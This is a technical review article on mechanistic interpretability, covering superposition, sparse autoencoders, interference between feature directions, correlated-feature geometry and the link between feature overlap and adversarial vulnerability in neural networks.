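# Telling real features from artefacts of compression and interference in neural networks

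## Features as directions and how they interfere

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the numbers inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Its basic unit is the *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents and computes with, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, and they have built tools that extract thousands or millions of such directions. Some of the extracted directions are not features. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap and interfere with one another, and the extraction tools add further distortions. An *artefact* is a direction or connection that a method reports but the model does not compute with, or one that exists only as a by-product of compression.

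### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its *activations*. Interpretability researchers mostly think of a list of, for example, 4,096 activations as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

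In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the central vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) is called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. As Shi, Li and colleagues explain in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a direction that one layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

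Part of the case for treating features as directions came from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. On this view, an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present in the input, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For two vectors of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. If all the feature directions are at right angles to each other, the other features don't affect the reading of any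 one feature.

A neuron is a single entry of the activation list in a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. (The residual stream has no neurons in this sense, because rotating the whole stream and undoing the rotation in the weights that read it would give the same model.) Some neurons match a single feature, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron might fire on legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script.

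A neuron can become polysemantic in more than one way. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that lie exactly along two neuron axes. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and the rotation loses no information. Researchers usually attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition instead, though some now argue that this explanation was wrong for many neurons.

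### Packing more features than dimensions

In *superposition*, a network represents more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. A space of *d* dimensions has only *d* directions at right angles to one another, and networks that need more are common. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, which has to choose among more than 128,000 vocabulary items using a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions.

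The standard demonstration is a tiny network from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input *x* is a list of made-up features. Each feature is 0 with probability *S*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high *S* means sparse features, ones that are rarely present. The network squeezes *x* into a shorter vector *h* and then tries to rebuild it:

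h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix *W* has one column W_i for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction in the smaller space. Wᵀh takes the dot product of *h* with every column, which gives one reading per feature. The bias *b* adds a constant to each reading, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight I_i for the importance of each feature:

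L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

When the network has only two dimensions for five features of differing importance, which features it keeps and how it arranges them depend on how sparse the features are. If they are always present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions along the same line. At 90% it keeps all five and arranges them as a pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU keeps only as many features as it has dimensions, however sparse the data.

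A smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows why packing features together can help. Suppose two independent features are each 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and we have a single number to store them in. If we store the first and always guess 0 for the second, the expected squared error is *p*, because the guess is wrong whenever the second feature is present. We can instead store the difference, h = x₁ − x₂, and read a positive *h* as the first feature and a negative *h* as the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both seem absent. That happens with probability *p*² and produces two errors, so the expected squared error is 2*p*². At *p* = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with packing and 0.05 without it. Packing gives a lower error whenever *p* is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as the features get rarer. However, it requires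 a nonlinear readout, because the best linear readout of *h* explains only half the variance of each feature, at any level of sparsity.

Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in the loss of their network. Very sparse data consists mostly of inputs with one active feature or none. When exactly one feature is active, at strength 1, the loss is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i·W_j + b_j)²

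The sum on the left shrinks as the network represents more features. The sum on the right is the *interference*, the disturbance that one active feature causes in the reading of another because their directions overlap. The ReLU removes interference from negative overlaps by setting it to zero, and a slightly negative bias removes interference from small positive overlaps too.

### The pentagon

The pentagon consists of five arrows of length 1, evenly spaced around a point in a plane and labelled A to E in order. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. Arrows that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.809.

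Suppose only A is active. Its own reading is 1, B and E each read 0.309, and C and D each read −0.809. The ReLU sets C and D to zero. A bias of −0.31 pushes B and E just below zero, so the ReLU sets them to zero as well, but the bias also lowers A's reading to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues observed that trained networks compensate by lengthening the arrows a little. For example, a length of 1.20 with a bias of −0.45 would bring A's reading back to about 1 and keep the others at zero.

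When two features are active, the result depends on which two they are. The table gives the readings after the bias and the ReLU, for arrows of length 1.

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers two active neighbours almost perfectly, because each adds 0.309 to the other, which offsets the bias. It fails in the last row, where A and C are active and B, which lies between them, is not. B reads 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618 before the bias and 0.31 after it, so it wrongly appears to be active. A and C each read only 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, which the bias reduces to zero. The sum of arrows A and C is exactly 0.618 times arrow B, so *h* is the same vector that B would produce on its own at strength 0.618, and no decoder could tell the two inputs apart. If each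 feature is active 5% of the time, about 1% of inputs contain exactly two active features that are not neighbours. The network makes errors on those inputs in exchange for better results on the other 99%.

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets by dividing its squared length by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the features, itself included. In the pentagon this is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 0.4, or two dimensions shared among five features. Each feature in an opposed pair gets one half, and a feature with a dimension to itself gets 1. In larger toy networks the values cluster around a few such fractions, which match triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. They call some of this structure "too elegant to be true" and say it is quite possibly specific to the toy networks.

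### Noise in high dimensions

No one expects neat pentagons in a space of thousands of dimensions. A better starting point there is to suppose that the feature directions are random, and Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, works out what follows. Two random arrows of length 1 in *d* dimensions have a dot product that is zero on average, with variance 1/*d*. If *k* features are active at full strength, the reading of an absent feature is a sum of *k* such overlaps, some positive and some negative. Their variances add up to *k*/*d*, so the noise has a typical size of

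√(k/d)

With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions this gives √(100/4096) ≈ 0.16, while a feature that is present reads about 1.

That margin is comfortable for any single feature, but errors add up across many features. Suppose a reader counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. That threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, and normally distributed noise crosses it about 7 times in 10,000. In a model with 100,000 absent features, about 70 of them will seem present on a typical input, alongside the 100 that are. The opposite error, a present feature that reads below 0.5, is rare because so few features are present.

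Adding dimensions fixes this fairly quickly. In Vompa's bound, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to *k* and to the logarithm of the total number of features. For the example above, roughly 13,400 dimensions would be enough to keep all 100,000 readings within 0.5 of the truth with 99% probability. (A guarantee for every possible combination of active features needs many more dimensions, and that number grows almost with the square of *k*.) The main constraint is the number of features active at the same moment, since there is ample room for the directions themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) calculated in *SynthSAEBench* that even with ten trillion random directions, a direction's largest overlap with any other averages below 0.1 once there are about 6,000 dimensions.

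All of this assumes random directions, but training does not place features at random. It can keep apart features that often occur together. It can also do the reverse, since according to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a network may arrange correlated features so that their interference reinforces the correct reading. Whether the estimate √(k/d) is too high or too low for a given language model therefore has to be measured.

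### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to recover the stock from the activations alone. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild the activations of the model under study. Given an activation vector *a*, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The list *z* is much longer than *a*. Its entries are the SAE's *latents*, and each latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, which can differ. To determine whether a latent is active, the SAE takes the dot product of the latent's encoder direction, a row of W_enc, with the activation, adds a bias, and keeps the result if it is positive. The decoder direction, a column of W_dec, is what the latent adds to the reconstruction â when it is active.

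Training minimises a loss with two terms, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write as

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' sizes, which pushes most latents to zero. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Without a pressure towards sparsity, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy its input perfectly and reveal nothing about it. But the penalty also grows with the size of each active latent, so training shrinks the values below what accurate reconstruction requires. A *TopK* SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest latents on each input. A popular variant, BatchTopK, applies the rule to a whole batch of inputs at once, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

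*L0* is the number of latents active on an input, and researchers usually report its average over many inputs. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls L0 the most direct measure of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues advise developers of new methods to train SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many other scores change with L0.

The word "latent" is deliberately neutral, since a latent may or may not correspond to a feature of the model. The researcher chooses the number of latents, so it is not a count of anything in the model. One SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active. Shi and colleagues point out that the paper on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warned that 30 million latents would not establish that 30 million features exist.

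We should also expect SAEs to make mistakes because an encoder reads the activation with one dot product and one cut-off per latent, much as the toy network does, so the interference that makes B appear in the pentagon can switch on a latent too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs under conditions that should suit them, on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. They scored how well each latent detected its closest true feature using F1, which reaches 1 only when a detector misses nothing and raises no false alarms. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct answers reached 0.974, so the activations contained most of the information the SAEs missed. One design, which selects its latents one after another, reconstructed the activations better than any other but was still poor at finding the true features, because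 it had fitted the interference noise. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

### Ablation, steering and other tests

Since nobody has a list of a language model's true features, researchers use indirect tests. The most basic test replaces the original activation with the reconstruction â and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. Karvonen and colleagues report this as "loss recovered", where 0 means the reconstruction is as bad as replacing the activation with zeros and 1 means it is as good as the original. If the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with zeros and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the score is 0.95.

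*Ablation* means removing a component or direction, by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measuring what changes. *Steering* means adding a direction to the activations, or setting a latent to a chosen value, to change the output. Both are interventions, so they can show that a component, direction or latent has an effect.

*Sparse probing* tests whether a concept can be detected from a few units. A researcher picks a concept, finds the one or few latents (or neurons) whose activations differ most between examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier on those alone. If the classifier does well, the concept is represented in a small number of units. The *auto-interpretability score* measures how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. One language model reads passages that activate the latent and describes what it responds to. A model given only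 that description then predicts which new passages will activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions.

A model can have a neuron that detects a feature and yet hardly depend on that neuron. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who used sparse probing to find single neurons that detect French text and then ablated them. Ablating one French neuron raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. An auto-interpretability score doesn't show whether the model uses a latent, because a latent can have an excellent description and no effect on what the model does.

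### Three kinds of compression

Compression matters here in three ways. First, the model packs many features into fewer dimensions during training. This makes the features interfere with one another, whether or not anyone studies the model.

An SAE compresses the researcher's description of the model. It replaces 4,096 numbers with a list many times as long, but perhaps only 50 entries in that list are nonzero, few enough for a person to inspect. If the SAE merges two features or adds one that the model doesn't have, the description is wrong but the model is unchanged.

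Engineers compress models so that they use less memory and computation. They *prune* a network by setting some of its weights to zero, or *quantize* it by storing each weight in fewer bits. A weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values. Both operations change the model itself, so they can damage existing features.

### What "genuine" could mean

Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature to check candidates against. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network discovers that people do not yet have a concept for. The third, which they used, counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it. They admitted that this definition is slightly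 circular. It is also hard to apply, because the sufficiently large network is usually not available.

In practice, people who call a feature genuine mean one or more of the following.

- The model learned it in training. The comparison here is a *null model*, a case known to contain no learned features, such as a network with random weights. If a method finds equally convincing features there, its findings in the trained model say little about training.
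- Another run finds it again. Training starts from random choices, which a number called the *seed* fixes. A direction that appears with one seed and not with the next may owe more to the seed than to the model.
- The model uses it. Removing it or changing it alters the model's behaviour, and does so by the route that the explanation claims.

Different criteria for a real feature can disagree. A simple classifier can read many properties of the input from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. A model may depend heavily on a feature that one SAE finds and another misses, because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim. The weakest is that the activations carry some information about a property. The strongest is that a feature-based explanation correctly predicts the results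 of experiments it was not fitted to. Evidence for one level is not automatically evidence for another.

"Use" also has to mean more than having an effect. In the pentagon, B's direction is a real feature, but the reading of 0.31 that appears when A and C are active is interference, and a later layer that acts on B's reading will still act on it. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability work, make the same point about the connections between features. They describe *virtual weights*, the direct effects found by multiplying the matrices in between. Overlap contaminates these weights with connections that are really there in the model but do nothing to lower its loss. For a direction or connection to count as one that the model computes with, its effect has to be part of how the model gets its answers right.

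## Overlapping directions: harmless, useful or exploited

Two overlapping directions interfere only on inputs where both are active, and the amount of interference depends on how strongly they are active. The cosine between them doesn't account for whether they are active together or how strongly. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, proposed a measure that accounts for both and applied it to SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. On this evidence, overlap between an SAE's latents is by itself a poor sign that the SAE has failed to separate the model's features, though researchers often treat it as one.

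### Effective interference

For two latents whose decoder directions have length 1, Costa and Tolooshams define the *effective interference* as

I = ρ × π × M

Here ρ is the dot product of the two decoder directions, π is the share of inputs on which both latents are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Three made-up pairs show how the factors trade off.

| Pair of latents | ρ | π | M | I |
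|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large overlap, never active together | 0.5 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Small overlap, often active together | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Large overlap, rarely active together | 0.4 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.04 |

Ranking by cosine would put the pair with an overlap of 0.5 first, although that overlap never affects a reconstruction. The other two pairs have the same I, but the often-active pair fires on one input in five with a product ρ × M of only 0.2, while the rarely active pair fires on one input in a thousand with a product of 40. An average can hide the rare, severe case, so the three factors are worth reporting as well as I.

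Most pairs in a real SAE are closer to the top row. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, of which 40 are active at a time, the average pair is active together on about six inputs in a million.

A positive I means that the overlap lengthens the reconstruction, not that it helps the SAE, let alone the model. Suppose two latents overlap by 0.5 and are both active at strength 1. Each contributes a squared length of 1 to the reconstruction, but their sum has a squared length of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. With an overlap of −0.5, it would be 1. Costa and Tolooshams call positive interference *constructive* and negative interference *destructive*, and the words refer only to this lengthening and shortening. The extra length is correct if the model's activation is that long; otherwise, the reconstruction overshoots.

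Another limitation is that π depends on which latents the encoder activates. If the encoder wrongly leaves a latent off whenever its neighbour is active, the pair counts as never active together and I is zero. The measure therefore describes how an SAE uses its latents and does not directly describe the underlying features.

### How an SAE accommodates overlap

Suppose a model has two features with directions of length 1 that overlap by 0.5, so they are 60 degrees apart. The simplest SAE uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, with no bias. When both features are present at strength 1, each latent gets 1 from its own feature and 0.5 from the other, for a total of 1.5, so the reconstruction is 50% too long. Costa and Tolooshams identify four ways training can deal with this. The table shows how each works in this example, with the bias and the gain set for inputs that contain both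 features.

| Design | Readings when both are present | Readings when only one is present |
|---|---|---|
| Shared directions, no adjustment | 1.50 and 1.50 | 1.00 and 0.50 |
| Latents turned to right angles | 1.22 and 1.22 | 0.97 and 0.26 |
| Bias of −0.5 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.50 and 0 |
| Encoder scaled by ⅔ | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| Separate encoder directions | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 0 |

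Turning each latent outwards by 15 degrees puts the two at right angles, and they then reconstruct any mixture of the two features exactly. However, the latents no longer point along the features, and when only one feature is present, the other feature's latent has an activation of 0.26.

A bias can subtract the average disturbance. For latent *i* the predicted value is

b_i = −Σ ρ_ij × (average strength of latent *j* when *i* is active)

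where the sum runs over the other latents. Since the bias is one fixed number, it subtracts the same amount when the neighbour is absent, and the reading falls to 0.50. Scaling the encoder down has a similar drawback.

The separate encoder does best because its direction for each latent is at right angles to the other latent's decoder direction. One latent's activity therefore doesn't affect the encoder's estimate of the other, even though the decoder directions still have an overlap of 0.5. In a full-sized SAE this works only approximately, because the best encoder differs slightly for each combination of active latents.

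Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, which have 768 dimensions. They trained four types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents and about 40 active per token, loosening the constraints one at a time. In the strictest design, only the pairs that were often and strongly active together ended up close to right angles. During training, the total squared overlap across all pairs went up, while the squared effective interference rose to a peak and then fell.

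They also derived why training would be selective. On an input that activates just two latents, of strengths z_i and z_j and directions d_i and d_j, a small training step of size η changes their squared overlap by about

−4ηρ² ‖z_i d_i − z_j d_j‖²

This is never positive, so the step pushes the two towards right angles, but it only happens on inputs where both are active. A pair that never meets feels no such push. (The derivation covers two latents and one plain gradient step. The experiments used 40 latents and a more elaborate optimiser, and showed the same tendency.)

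When the SAE had a bias, an adjustable scale or a separate encoder, many of the frequently paired latents kept a positive overlap. The learned biases and scales tracked the predicted values, most closely in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Decoder overlaps were largest with separate encoders, but each latent's encoder hardly responded to its partner's decoder direction, as in the bottom row of the table. At the same L0, the TopK version left 8.3% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.8% for the strictest design.

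With separate encoders, the positive and negative interaction terms together came to roughly 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstruction, and 15–25% remained after they cancelled. Public SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, which other researchers had trained with different recipes, generally showed even larger interactions. Most of the controlled comparisons used a single seed, but the same pattern appeared across four SAE types and two language models, which makes it hard to regard overlapping decoder directions as a defect in themselves. To find out whether one latent contaminates another, researchers should compare the decoder direction of the first with the encoder direction of the second.

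### Overlap between related features

So far overlap has been something to compensate for. It can also be the cheapest way to store features that tend to occur together.

In the extreme case, two features are always present together and the network has one dimension for them. It can give each a direction of length 0.707 along that dimension. Each feature then contributes 0.707² = 0.5 to its own reading and gets the other 0.5 as interference from its partner, so both read 1. The squared weights add up to 1, whereas those of two separate directions of length 1 would total 2. *Weight decay*, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the shared arrangement. The shared arrangement fails if one feature appears alone, because both then read 0.5.

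Real features fall between this case and the independent features of the usual toy models. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports experiments on real text where the true features are known. The input is a list of 10,000 common English words, each marked 1 if it occurs in a stretch of Wikipedia text and 0 if not. The network is a larger version of the toy autoencoder that produced the pentagon. It must compress the list into a few hundred or a thousand dimensions and then reconstruct it.

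The word "Beatles" is the clearest example of constructive interference. The network reconstructed it poorly when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the network accounted for more than half of the variance in "Beatles" and in the band members' surnames, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages containing it. The bias and the ReLU also acted on this feature, suppressing it when the context suggested "Beatles" but the word was absent.

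In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear readout alone was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU. Related words also formed clusters, most visibly when the network had few dimensions or was trained with weight decay.

This complicates the tests for a genuine feature. If the direction for "Lennon" contributes to the reading of "Beatles", removing it will also weaken "Beatles". That contribution helps the network get its answer right, but an experimenter who expected independent features could mistake it for contamination.

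### Rings of months and weekdays

Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles. The directions for neighbouring days or months overlap a great deal, which is hard to explain if training only pushes features apart.

In the Wikipedia data, the months have a circular pattern of co-occurrence. "January" appears more often with "December" and "February" than with "August". Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, produces a ring of months from the word counts alone. The month directions in the trained network form the same ring. A linear readout recovered 98% of the months' variance, although no two of their directions were at right angles.

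The direction for "Christmas" is close to the one for "December" on this ring of months, so "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". Twelve evenly spaced vectors of equal length add up to zero, and the network's twelve month vectors nearly cancel in the same way. A passage that mentions every month therefore doesn't make the "Christmas" feature appear active.

Whether the ring appears depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features whose correlations ran in a circle, the features formed a ring when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions they formed opposed pairs, and with 12 each feature had its own dimension. In the Wikipedia network, too, the directions for the months moved towards right angles as the number of dimensions grew. The first ten Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement up to a larger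 number of dimensions.

A ring can also form without correlation. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, place the numbers on a circle even if no two numbers occur together more often than any others. This is because the networks compute with the sine and cosine of an angle, and plotting those two values gives a circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls such quantities *value-coding features*, in contrast to *presence-coding features* like "this word occurs".

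In a similar experiment, a network learned to predict where one US city lay relative to another, such as north-west or south-east. Its internal representation contained a map. Keeping only the directions for the map coordinates and replacing the rest, over 90% of the dimensions, with their averages reduced accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%. Removing the coordinates instead reduced it to 22.4%. The network computed with the two coordinates, which determined the positions of the thousand cities.

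The practical test is whether neighbours on the ring occur together in the data. If they do, the ring may be a compressed record of separate features; otherwise, it more likely comes from a few continuous values that the task requires. An SAE might cover either kind of ring with a dozen latents, one for each stretch, but if the ring comes from continuous values, listing the latents as separate features would miss what the model computes.

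### Pushing latents apart

Several SAE designs discourage overlap during training. Costa and Tolooshams cite OrtSAE, by Korznikov and colleagues, as an example of a penalty across the whole dictionary. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use a penalty of this kind, adding the squared dot products between decoder directions to the reconstruction error:

‖â − a‖ / ‖a‖ + λ Σ (d_i·d_j)²

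λ sets the strength of the penalty on overlap. One reason to penalise overlap is to make interventions cleaner. If two directions overlap by 0.4, steering along one with strength 10 changes the reading of the other by 4, whereas it would change nothing if they were at right angles. Another reason is to help the SAE find the right directions. Infinitely many sets of directions can rebuild the same activations, so an SAE with no preference for near-right angles may settle on the wrong set. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) attributes this argument to Till.

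A penalty can also remove duplicates. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE whose top-level latents each have a group of more specific ones beneath them. Its penalty pushes the encoder direction of each top-level latent away from the decoder directions of the others, to prevent the SAE from learning duplicates, such as several latents for "dog". The penalty also greatly reduced the number of latents that never fire.

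However, a penalty on every pair can barely reduce the average overlap below its random level. With 16,384 directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions, the average squared overlap can't go below 0.00124, and random directions average 0.00130. Nearly all the overlap that the penalty could remove is therefore above the random level, and it comes from duplicates but also from clusters of related features and rings. The formula penalises two copies of "dog" as much as an equally large overlap between "December" and "Christmas". It also penalises pairs that are never active together and so don't interfere.

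In the example of latents turned to right angles, the reconstruction was perfect and the overlap was zero, but both latents pointed 15 degrees away from the features. A researcher who judged that SAE by its error and overlap would prefer it to one whose latents matched the features. The Wikipedia autoencoder would be a good place to test whether this happens at scale, since the word directions there are known.

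A milder approach encourages right angles only where they seem appropriate. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces an SAE that selects one latent, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and picks the next latent to explain what is left. This favours directions at right angles to those already chosen for that input, without requiring right angles across the whole dictionary. The method is meant for hierarchies in which directions overlap little between levels and more within them. But selecting latents one after another can also produce artefacts, since an SAE with this design fitted interference noise in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data.

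### Inputs that exploit overlap

On ordinary inputs, few features are active, and their disturbances have mixed signs and mostly cancel. An *adversarial example* is an input changed so slightly that a person would still classify it correctly, but the model gets it wrong. Such a change can make the disturbances add up instead of cancelling.

Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and a small change to the input shifts each of them by 0.1. If the signs are random, the total effect on the target is typically about 0.05. If someone chooses every sign so that the effects add, the total is 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, which a bias sized for the random case will not suppress.

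Elhage and colleagues first linked superposition to adversarial vulnerability when they found that the vulnerability of their toy networks rose in step with the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much vulnerability in practice comes from superposition, because there are other good explanations.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism in more detail. Their small networks had to identify which of several groups of numbers had the largest total, after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there were groups. The correct answer can be recomputed after any change to the input, so an apparent error is always a real one. They used the overlaps between the group directions to calculate the most damaging small change, and compared it with the changes that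 an automatic search found. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for six groups in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 groups in 30. When the network had as many dimensions as groups, the search failed in all 1,000 attempts at every size of change they tried.

Attacks also carried over between networks with similar overlaps. With uncorrelated inputs, networks from different seeds arranged their directions differently, and an attack built for one network worked on a different one 5% of the time. With strongly correlated inputs, the arrangements were nearly identical, and attacks carried over 98% of the time.

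For image classifiers the evidence is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each class other than the original and target, they compared its overlap with the attack direction to the attack's effect on it. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network was a poor classifier, with 59% accuracy against 89%, but the same trend appeared in networks without a narrow layer when stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions they effectively used. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

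One of their findings seems to contradict the work on constructive interference. When two groups of numbers tended to be active together, the network put their directions at right angles, whereas the Wikipedia autoencoder placed the directions of co-occurring words closer together. The tasks may explain the difference. Choosing the larger of two totals requires the network to tell the groups apart, while an autoencoder can use one word as evidence for another. If that is right, correlation in the data doesn't determine the arrangement on its own, and no single rule about overlap will apply to every layer of a language model.

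Adversarial attacks also change how many SAE latents are active. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained SAEs on ResNet18, an image classifier, and counted the active latents on 100,000 images before and after small adversarial changes. In the last of the network's four main stages, a strong, multi-step attack raised the average count from 126 to 351. A simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128, although it raised the first-stage count from 33 to 42.

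Gorton and Lewis attribute the extra active latents to interference that switches on many features at once. The rise is consistent with that, but some of it could come from the SAE, whose encoder was trained on ordinary images and may encode unusual activations inaccurately. Comparing the attack with random changes of the same size would help separate the two explanations. For now, a latent that fires on a manipulated image is weak evidence that the image contains what the latent usually detects, and weak evidence that the model has represented it.

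### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If overlap causes the vulnerability, then *adversarial training*, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis found that it did in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The average overlap in the ordinary networks was about twice that in the adversarially trained ones. But the amount of superposition did not fully explain vulnerability, which dipped when the features formed opposed pairs. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict.

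No one can count the true features of ResNet18, so Gorton and Lewis used SAE reconstruction accuracy as an indirect measure of its superposition. At the same L0, SAEs reconstructed the model's activations more accurately when it had been adversarially trained. Gorton and Lewis took this to mean less superposition, and could think of no other explanation.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured something different and got mixed results. They took each latent's share p_i of the total activation in an SAE and calculated an effective number of features,

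F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one latent has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition, which correlated at 0.94 with reference values in toy networks.

Adversarial training raised the number of effective features, F, in some networks and lowered it in others. F as much as doubled on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Networks with eight hidden units lost effective features, while networks with 512 gained them. In ResNet-18, F halved in some early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity gain features that help resist attacks, while networks without it are forced to use fewer features.

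The two ResNet results don't strictly contradict each other. F measures how evenly an SAE spreads its activity, and an activation could involve more latents yet be easier to reconstruct. Both numbers also depend on the SAE, and Bereska and colleagues warn that F is only good for comparisons under identical settings. Still, the two numbers can't both be straightforward measures of superposition, and because they disagree, we can't claim that robust networks always have less of it.

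Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition in the toy networks by making them abandon the features that are easiest to corrupt. In a test with 30 strong features (multiplied by 6) and 70 weak ones (multiplied by 0.2), the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four levels of sparsity. The ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

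The match is exact, but the set-up nearly guarantees it. The attacks were 10% as long as the average input, and the strong features account for almost all of that input's length. At 90% sparsity, an attack is therefore roughly 0.9 long. Weak features never exceed 0.2, so an attack is several times larger than it needs to be to cancel any one of them. The experiment shows how robustness can lower superposition by leaving fewer features to pack. It doesn't explain why Bereska and colleagues found more effective features in some networks after adversarial training.

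## A harmful connection in a one-layer language model

Overlap between feature directions also distorts the connections between features. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic trained a small one-layer transformer and found that its strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection really exists in the model, but on that data it can only make predictions slightly worse.

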